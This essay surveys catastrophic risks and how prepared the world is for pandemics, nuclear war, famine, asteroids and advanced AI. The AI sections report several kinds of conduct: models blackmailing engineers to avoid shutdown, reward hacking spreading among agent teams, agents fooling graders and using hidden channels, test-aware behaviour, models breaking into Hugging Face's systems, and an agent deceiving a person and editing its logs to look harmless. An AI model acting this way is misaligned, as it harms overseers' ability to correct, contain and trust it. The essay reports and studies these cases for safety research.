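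Jedlička (2026) also emphasizes resistance in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that theories of gradual disempowerment describe feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, as if the public would simply watch. In 1811–12 the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and American screenwriters have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organize. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in Europe, China and the United States because their laws and institutions differ, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

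Jedlička is right that a passive public is implausible, but resistance doesn't always succeed. The Luddites did not stop the spread of machinery. Strikes have often worked better because employers needed the strikers, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of leverage. Workers who want to resist would therefore have to win lasting protections while employers still need their labor. A country that kept people in charge could show others how to do it, but it could also fall behind and come under pressure to give in.

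### Permanent or merely long-lived

Lock-in need not mean that change is impossible. One definition quoted in *What is lock-in?* requires only that some feature of the world will very probably last for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. MacAskill prefers the phrase "persistent path-dependence", because rulers might be free to change course but never want to. For example, whether the United States or China dominated the world after superintelligence might matter indefinitely, even if the winner's system of government later changed dramatically.

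MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. He therefore expects this century to settle a substantial part of how well the future goes, though he says he isn't confident. Variance would also fall if people locked in good institutions, so his figure is not a probability of catastrophe.

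A regime's age is poor evidence that it is permanent. If a regime has lasted 100 years, its yearly chance of falling is probably below 2.3%, because at any higher rate it would have had less than a one in ten chance of surviving that long. To have even odds of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of falling would have to be about one in 1.4 million, which is more than 30,000 times lower. Observing the regime for another century would do little to show that its chance of falling is that low.

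Better evidence would come from checking whether people could still regain control. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost both their influence over the future and any realistic means of restoring it. Delegating decisions to AI does not meet that definition if people can still overrule or replace the system. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Those figures would show how much influence people had lost, but not whether they could get it back. A more direct test would be to suspend an AI system for a month and see whether people could still do its work.

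## How prepared the world is for pandemics, nuclear war and famine

Preparing for a catastrophe means detecting the danger early, preventing it, responding if prevention fails, and keeping the means to recover. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* lists measures that governments could fund now. Monitoring wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material could reveal a new disease early. Making laboratories safer and taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert could help prevent disasters. Governments could respond better to a pandemic if they had already developed protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause one. Refuges could help survivors rebuild.

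How much each of the four parts matters depends on the hazard. An intercontinental missile arrives within about half an hour, so safety depends almost entirely on preventing its launch. Astronomers can often predict an asteroid's path decades ahead, which leaves plenty of time to respond.

### Why societies tend to prepare too little

Protection against a global catastrophe is a public good. Countries benefit from it whether or not they pay, so each has a reason to let others pay. Shulman and Thornley consider a hypothetical $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their conservative figures, it would cost the United States more than it was worth to Americans, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid. The theory predicts too little protection rather than none, because a large country may gain enough from a cheaper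 measure to pay for it alone.

Short terms of office also give leaders less reason to prepare. On Shulman and Thornley's estimates, a disaster that kills at least five billion people has about a 0.7% chance of happening in any four-year term, so a leader who ignored the danger would finish the term without such a disaster more than 99 times out of 100. Voters do little to correct this. In a 2009 study of American elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparation.

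Growiec and Prettner point out in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that people also find it easy to dismiss a risk that has never come true. Nobody would survive extinction to learn from that mistake. A lack of precedent can't be the whole explanation, though. Specialists in biological security expected governments to overspend in panic after Covid-19 and then lose interest, but Ord observes that the panic never came.

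People's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. In an American experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people think about human deaths in a similar way, a disaster that threatens billions will get little more attention than one that threatens millions.

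### Impatience in the face of extinction

Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, argue that even people who accept the risk of extinction may be reluctant to spend money on preventing it. In their model, *M* is the yearly chance that humanity dies out and *m* is the yearly chance that any one person dies while humanity survives. A selfish person gives consumption *t* years from now a weight of

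(1 − *M*)^*t* × (1 − *m*)^*t*

because they may not live to enjoy it. People who care about their descendants as much as themselves worry less about their own deaths. If births exactly replace deaths, the weight becomes

(1 − *M*)^*t*

Extinction, unlike a parent's death, leaves no children to benefit from investments made today. A benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value if the annual risk of extinction is 0.1%, but only 61% if the risk is 1%. People who come to believe the risk is higher therefore care less about the future and see less value in investments that take a long time to produce benefits, including investments in preventing extinction.

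Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for a measure that people believe will work. In their model, if the yearly risk stays constant at *M*, humanity's expected future lasts 1/*M* years. Permanently lowering the risk from 0.2% to 0.1% would therefore extend that future from 500 years to 1,000, while lowering it from 1% to 0.1% would extend it from 100 years to 1,000. Such a measure is more valuable when the initial risk is higher. The paradox applies to measures that leave most of the danger in place, since they protect a future that will probably be short anyway.

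The effect is also small at the levels of risk that most people in this debate accept. Economists usually assume that people discount the future by about 5% a year. Ord's one-in-six estimate comes to about 0.18% a year, so adding it would raise the rate only to about 5.2%. Growiec and Prettner also say that governments now act as if the risk were close to zero, in which case it can't be making them impatient. Their model is more useful as a warning to campaigners that frightening people without offering a credible remedy could backfire. Even so, Soares, who hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade, has spent his career trying to prevent extinction.

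### The case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations count for nothing. They use the same cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution.

They start from Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics over a century, and include his 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than the tenth of humanity used in most forecasting studies. The world will have fewer than nine billion people over the next decade, so such a catastrophe would kill more than half of them. An American alive today therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the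 next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then add up the cost of a ten-year programme:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence plan from the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended to ten years | $176 billion |
| National network to monitor water for new pathogens | $122 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |
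| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |

The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume that the programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. For 330 million Americans, each of whom would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in the catastrophe, that saves about 181,500 lives on average. American agencies put a money value on such savings by looking at what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years gives

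$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion

About $517 billion of this would go to Americans alive today, so the programme passes the test even if only their interests are counted. Shulman and Thornley actually expect a reduction of 0.5 points. With that figure and more typical values for the other inputs, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is their judgement and not a measurement. The programme breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 points, roughly a thirtieth of the risk they start from. That seems modest if the starting risk is right. But they count all of Ord's AI risk as if it would kill at least five billion people, although an existential catastrophe could leave most people alive under machine rule. Someone who thinks the total risk is a hundred times lower would value eliminating it entirely at only about $120 billion,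 and would reject the programme on these grounds.

Such a sceptic should still accept most of the biological spending. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, and the biological measures in the table cost about $30 billion a year. This argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event, so it is the best evidence that governments spend too little.

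Cost-benefit analysis gives much weaker support to refuges, the fourth part of preparedness. A refuge designed to help civilization recover would save few people alive today, so the present generation has little reason to pay for it. Shulman and Thornley want governments to build refuges only to the extent that citizens are willing to fund them for the sake of future generations. They think voters would stop supporting a policy that demanded large sacrifices for those generations.

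### Pandemics after Covid-19

The scientific response to Covid-19 went much better than the political one. Vaccines had typically taken decades to develop, yet companies had several ready within a year, including the first successful ones to use messenger RNA. But countries pulled together for only a few months before old political divisions returned. Ord had thought very highly of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the American Centers for Disease Control, but both disappointed him. He mentions a theory that they once had the necessary skills but lost them through disuse.

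Governments tried to repair the international system in May 2025, when the World Health Assembly adopted what WHO calls the world's first Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty. It is not yet in force, because countries can't sign it until they settle an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products made from them. According to the Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, richer countries want quick access to samples and genetic data, which some proposals would make anonymous, and have resisted requiring companies that use them to sign enforceable contracts. Developing countries fear they would hand over the data and then wait for vaccines with no guaranteed share.

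The talks failed again at the May 2026 assembly. In November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) announced that countries now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly. Sixty of them must then ratify the agreement. The United States, which has the world's largest drug industry, left WHO in January 2026. The delay is a bad sign for cooperation, though laboratories can still share samples voluntarily, much as Chinese scientists chose to publish the Covid-19 genome in January 2020.

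Some of the most promising defences against pandemics don't need a treaty. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms. Ord thinks if China had been using it in 2019, doctors would have learned they were facing a new relative of SARS and would probably have acted fast. He also favours cleaning indoor air with filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Surprisingly few people caught Covid-19 on planes, which filter their air well. These tools would work against a new virus and would also reduce colds and flu, so governments could justify them without believing any estimate of existential risk.

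Controls on engineered pathogens are patchier. Many companies that sell made-to-order DNA check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but few countries require them to. When Kevin Esvelt's team ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, 36 sent them. In 2024 the United States introduced a framework to make federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Screening software has improved, however. After researchers led by Microsoft showed in 2025 that AI could redesign toxins to evade it, they helped write a patch that caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

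The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* that its budget of $1.4 million was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. That figure is several years old, and in 2022 the member states agreed to add one post to the convention's tiny staff. The organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons employs about 500 people. Ord's proposed budget of $80 million a year would narrow the gap, and nearly 190 member states could easily afford it. Inspectors would still struggle to find a secret programme, because a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

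Scientists gave an unusually early warning about mirror bacteria, the hypothetical microbes that immune systems might fail to recognize. In December 2024, 38 of them, including some who had hoped to build mirror cells, urged colleagues in the journal *Science* not to create such bacteria and funders not to support the work. They thought creating mirror bacteria would take at least another decade. Prevention is easiest at this stage, since few people have yet invested money or careers in the technology. But the appeal is not binding, and it will be harder to uphold as the necessary tools spread.

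### Fewer warheads and fewer limits

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda et al., 2025) estimates that the world's nuclear arsenals shrank by 83%, from a peak of about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026. But most of the reduction took place in the 1990s, and today's weapons are more capable.

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired earlier, so it is now a misleading guide to the trend. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put the number available for use at 9,745, about 130 more than a year before, though part of the increase comes from a reassessment of Russia's forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, but has only about 620 warheads. Even 1,000 Chinese warheads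 in 2030 would be about a quarter of the usable stockpile of either Russia or the United States, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) reports that under the treaty the two countries also inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapons movements. But Russia had stopped inspections and data exchanges in 2023, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*, so much of this monitoring ended before the treaty did. The American government argued that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense while China's arsenal was growing without limits.

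The United States and Russia still have some safeguards now that the treaty has ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* records that Russian officials promised to keep to its central limits as long as the United States did. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* adds that both countries still use Cold War measures, such as warning each other before missile tests. Each runs a round-the-clock centre for urgent messages. On September 11, 2001, the Americans used theirs to assure Moscow that their heightened alert was not aimed at Russia. China has few such arrangements with Russia and barely any with the United States. Experts who spoke to NPR did not expect an immediate arms race.

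On November 19, 2026, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss how to reduce nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no talks on reducing weapons. The five main nuclear powers had endorsed the same sentence in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, so the words alone are poor evidence of safety. More encouragingly, the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observes that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the other two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

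Few countries have prepared for nuclear war. Switzerland is an exception, with enough shelter space for its whole population. Shelters can protect people from fallout for a few weeks, but they can't replace the harvests that would fail if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun.

### Food without sunlight

Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate by Rodriguez that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would cause a famine that killed 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman thinks severe cooling is less likely and emergency measures more likely to succeed, but he and Thornley still expect billions of deaths. Some scientists doubt that smoke from a nuclear war would have such effects. A huge volcanic eruption could also dim the sun. Tambora's eruption in 1815 blocked much less sunlight than a nuclear war might, but it still ruined harvests in Europe and North America the following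 summer.

A person needs about 2,100 calories a day, which 0.6 kilograms of grain can provide, so feeding everyone for a year would take about 1.8 billion tonnes. The world stores roughly 900 million tonnes of cereals, enough for six months if shared perfectly. It harvests about three billion tonnes a year, much of which goes to animals and fuel. Even if the harvest fell by 40%, there would be enough calories for everyone, provided that people ate the grain themselves and countries kept trading. If it fell by 90% for several years, no realistic stockpile would be enough.

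For the severe case, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a research group founded in 2017, studies foods that need little or no sunlight. People could grow seaweed, plant hardier crops closer to the equator, turn wood into sugar at converted paper mills, and feed natural gas to edible bacteria. Most of these methods work on a small scale, but nobody has tried to expand one fast enough to feed a continent in an emergency. Trade is another weakness, because governments tend to ban food exports when prices rise, as several did in 2008 and 2022.

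Governments have barely begun to plan for years of failed harvests. Switzerland requires companies to store about three to four months' supply of the main staples, which would help in an ordinary crisis but would not last through a crisis that long. In 2023, researchers proposed a plan for Argentina that covers a sudden loss of sunlight. A 2022 American law ordered the government to assess global catastrophic risks and plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Pilot factories and written plans would cost little compared with the programme in Shulman and Thornley's table, and could help after an eruption as well as a war. Food is therefore probably where a small amount of money could improve preparedness most.

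### The asteroid exception

Governments have prepared best for asteroids. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and astronomers have now found over 95% of them. None of these is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Congress also asked NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half. An asteroid that size could destroy a city or devastate a region, though it would not endanger humanity.

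NASA has also tested a way to deflect asteroids. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, a moon about 160 metres across that orbits a larger asteroid. NASA would have counted a 73-second change in the moon's orbital period as a success, and the collision shortened the period by about 33 minutes. The mission cost roughly $325 million. It gave engineers a measured result to work from, though it does not prove that they could deflect a much larger object or one they found late.

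By Ord's figures, an engineered pandemic is more than 30,000 times as likely as an asteroid to cause an existential catastrophe this century. The world is nevertheless better defended against asteroids, partly because they are much easier to deal with. One country could afford the whole programme, astronomers could count what they had found, and nobody had a commercial or military reason to keep asteroids on a dangerous course. Pathogen research and nuclear weapons have powerful users who believe they need them, so spending more money would solve only part of the problem.

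## How prepared the world is for advanced AI

Ord attributes more than half of this century's existential risk to AI, so the claim that the world is unprepared depends more on AI than on any other hazard. An AI catastrophe might also come with much less warning than an asteroid strike, because AI systems could soon do most of the research that produces better AI. In 2026, companies and governments had several chances to show how quickly they notice a dangerous fault in an AI system and how well they correct it.

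### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "intelligence explosion" for a period in which AI does so much research that its abilities improve rapidly. They argue that this would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the amount of mental work AI could do was growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the work. Once AI did as much research as all human researchers together, the same growth would multiply the total within months.

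More research doesn't bring proportionally more discoveries, because researchers make the easy ones first and often duplicate one another's work. Allowing for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold in a decade to produce a century's worth of progress in that time. In their cautious scenario, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement, but once AI's research effort matches that of humans, it still grows fivefold every year. Over ten years, it would grow about ten-million-fold (5^10). Even if slow experiments and scarce equipment raised the required increase to 10,000-fold, this growth would be about a thousand times greater.

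Progress would be faster still if better AI software led to further improvements without any new hardware. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each doubling in the software's performance lets AI produce *r* more doublings in the next round. If *r* is below 1, the total number of doublings is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

The software improves fourfold before stopping if *r* is 0.5, and 32-fold if *r* is 0.8. If *r* stays at 1 or more, the software keeps improving until it reaches some other limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an accelerating loop is about as likely as not.

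To show how such a pace would affect decisions, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course.

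Narayanan's objection about slow experiments applies here too. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that average progress could still be very fast even if medicine did not advance, provided that fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced fast enough. AI's recent proofs of famous conjectures fit that forecast. But the reply also weakens the case for alarm, because a century's worth of new mathematics would not by itself produce a new weapon. Most of the weapons MacAskill and Moorhouse fear would require laboratories or factories, where progress would be slower until robots could do the physical work. Hacking is an exception, since an attacker needs only computers.

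### What cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems besides alignment are worth preparing for now. These are problems that could arrive before a trustworthy superintelligence, and problems whose solutions will work only if people start early. Some people think alignment is the only problem worth preparing for, because a misaligned superintelligence will take over and the other problems won't matter, while an aligned one can be asked to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for problems that will probably come late, such as nanotechnology.

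| Challenge | What could go wrong | Why some preparation can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI fakes good behaviour in training and later seizes control | Nobody may yet have a trustworthy superintelligence to help |
| Takeover by people | A leader uses obedient AI to seize a country | The winner would control any stronger AI that came later |
| New weapons | Enough insect-sized armed drones to kill everyone could fit in one large aircraft hangar | Attackers may have them before defenders are ready |
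| Damage to public debate | AI argues persuasively for falsehoods, or people stop trusting sound arguments | Persuasive AI may arrive before fact-checking AI that people trust |
| Digital minds | Companies create vast numbers of AI systems that may be conscious | Early laws and customs may be hard to change |
| Resources in space | One country claims far more than the Earth contains | The last major space treaty has stood for nearly 60 years, so new rules could last as long |

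MacAskill and Moorhouse want early agreements to share power. One could be between the United States and China, with each promising to share power if it won the race to superintelligence. A country might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of a vastly richer world to a 20% chance of controlling all of it. But the winner could break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible would be very difficult.

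Some of their other proposals are much easier. In 2025, British and American officials who handled sensitive material could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. Governments could change their rules and train staff before an emergency. They could also agree in advance on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning research. Otherwise a series of modest advances might never seem urgent enough to act on.

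### Teaching an AI system why

Anthropic has published some of the best evidence that developers can correct a fault in an AI system. In 2025 its researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers who were about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced this behaviour in its own model, Claude.

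They trace the behaviour mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, but in the dilemmas Claude acted on its own and used tools such as email. They think it fell back on what it had learned from older text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, Claude misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a different name.

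They then trained copies of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different material and tested each copy on three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts are in tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes.

| Extra training | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
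| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, though it used one twenty-eighth as much material and the conversations resembled the tests much less. The model trained on them also did best on a broader check for misbehaviour. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

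Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on close copies of the test before releasing it, and the model hardly ever resorted to blackmail when tested. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. Such training can therefore improve a model's test results without removing the fault that the test was meant to detect.

Kutasov and colleagues caution that Opus 4.5's score of zero on these dilemmas doesn't guarantee safety. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate it would have a 5% chance of passing them all. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million similar tasks. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training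 rewards cheating, and they say that aligning superintelligence is an unsolved problem.

Anthropic noticed a fault, investigated the cause and found which remedies only hid it. Some researchers expect this process to be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, saying that the company can improve its safeguards gradually along with its models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would suffice, argues that no new model will suddenly become strong enough to dominate the world, so researchers can fail many times and learn from each failure.

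But the correction took Anthropic about six months, from the release of Claude 4 in May 2025 to that of Opus 4.5 in November. If technology were advancing ten times as fast as usual, six months would bring five years' worth of change. Kutasov and colleagues say that a tendency to blackmail could not yet cause a catastrophe at the models' present level of ability, which is why Anthropic had time to correct it. Yudkowsky's argument about a single critical try concerns a system capable enough for such a tendency to cause a catastrophe.

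Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a different objection in *The Curve Bends You* (2026). He thinks the companies plan to fix today's models and then have them work out how to align their successors, and that each generation would magnify the errors of the last. Anthropic's experiments support both sides. Claude wrote and revised the advice conversations, and the failure rate was 1% with its final revision of the answers and 19% without it. But when the researchers used an older AI grader to choose examples of good behaviour, the results were worse than with simple filtering, apparently because the grader had poor judgement about such cases. The researchers could tell which model had helped because they had a test that neither model had designed. They may not have such a test for a system that understands the problem better than they do.

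### Cheating that spreads

Companies increasingly deploy AI agents in teams, but most safety tests examine one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. The agents wrote computer programs and submitted them to automatic tests, one of which was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to get past the faulty test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault.

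In the first experiment, only 7% of the agents working alone cheated. In teams that could see one another's earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread because other agents could read how the cheats worked. About a third of the agents who saw one then cheated themselves.

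Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

Warnings worked better in small teams. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut that to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. The cheating also did not carry over to a second problem, on which every agent in the networks followed the rule.

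All the tasks were programming problems, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary use. Passing a faulty test is also very different from seizing power. But the results are a strong reason to test agents in groups, because a developer who tested these agents only one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they cheat in a group.

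A Google DeepMind study suggests that agents can sometimes help police one another. According to *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* in The Indian Express, researchers gave 100 agents unsolved mathematical problems and a shared message board. Within an hour, some had found a way to fool the grader, and the trick spread. Other agents then checked the false proofs, warned their peers, organized boycotts and proposed repairs to the grader, all without human prompting. The researchers concluded that developers should give agents channels that people can monitor, since agents without them may create hidden ones.

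### Whether people can see what AI is doing

The UK's AI Security Institute has found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than it expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

Testing is difficult partly because a capable model may recognize a test and change its behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about a test's purpose obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in use. These results suggest that the tests are useful, at least for current models. But OpenAI also finds that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, so developers must keep rebuilding their tests.

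Researchers have made more progress on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire examined the neurons of an openly available language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimated that about 90% had one main function, which would make networks much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, reports that some people claimed the field had almost solved interpretability, while some specialists called the work merely fine. He considers it an important advance but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon. Developers would still have to work out how huge numbers of neurons combine to produce a plan.

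### The failures of summer 2026

OpenAI had warning signs for weeks before its models attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that an OpenAI team had noticed by May 26 that models under test were reaching the internet. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

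Almost eight weeks passed between the first sign of the attack and its discovery, and the agents did much of their work in 13 hours. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, gives a less flattering account, in which Hugging Face announced an intrusion first and OpenAI later had to admit that its models were responsible.

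OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem. OpenAI later concluded that its models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and it still considers this the most severe such incident it has found. It promised stricter isolation for its tests and closer monitoring.

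More cases soon came to light. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems after an outside tester mistakenly gave the models internet access. In a test by the AI Security Institute, an agent invented several identities to persuade a real person to accept malicious code. When someone else raised the alarm, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

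Transformer writes that in every case people took at least several days to detect the behaviour, and sometimes months. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* says researchers halted the institute's test after about an hour, so the two figures may measure different things. Either way, even organizations that specialize in testing dangerous abilities did not always contain the models they were testing.

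The disclosures also show that people can learn from AI failures. The companies and the institute published embarrassing ones, which let others look for the same faults. None of the incidents came close to an existential catastrophe, and people regained control each time. But this record is weaker evidence about a more capable AI system, which might need only a few hours to do irreversible damage.

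### Restraint and its limits

Some of the pressure for caution comes from the companies' own staff. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested that AI researchers could together refuse to work for companies that crossed certain lines. They urged researchers to act soon, before AI can replace them and they lose this influence. In October 2026, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that the companies were not nearly careful enough. According to Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson is not especially worried about existential risk, so unusual fears about superintelligence don't explain his criticism. Robinson thinks new rules won't be enough unless the companies' culture changes.

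Company leaders Amodei and Altman also called for a slowdown in September. That month, OpenAI postponed a stock-market flotation that could have been the largest ever, which Galetti attributes to worries about safety. Delaying a flotation can cost a company money, but it doesn't slow the development of its models. A company that slows down alone risks losing its lead to a rival, so the executives' appeals may change little without an agreement or a law, even if they are sincere.

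The American government has shown that it can delay a model. In July 2026 a departing White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said that President Trump would never create a formal licensing system for AI. But Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #176 Part 2* that the White House was already using emergency powers to hold back the most advanced models. GPT-5.6 reached the public that month after a delay. The government therefore seems more capable than the lack of a licensing law suggests. Mowshowitz complains, however, that the process is opaque and arbitrary. Companies can't prepare for a standard that officials haven't written down, and the public can't tell whether a delay made a model safer.

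Britain has nearly the opposite arrangement. Its AI Security Institute has the expertise to test leading models before release, but no power to approve or ban them. The European Union's AI Act has binding rules, but Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* argues that they wrongly focus on individual models, much as financial regulators focused on individual banks before the 2008 crisis and missed the danger in the system as a whole. Vaid's results support this criticism, since the same model behaved very differently alone and in a group. Around 1,200 agents eventually used the hidden message system that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Liability law may also struggle with such a case, because it depends on finding one actor whose action caused the harm.

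### Proposals for an international halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio were among those who signed it. The following month, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model. Inspectors would track advanced chips and check how their owners used them.

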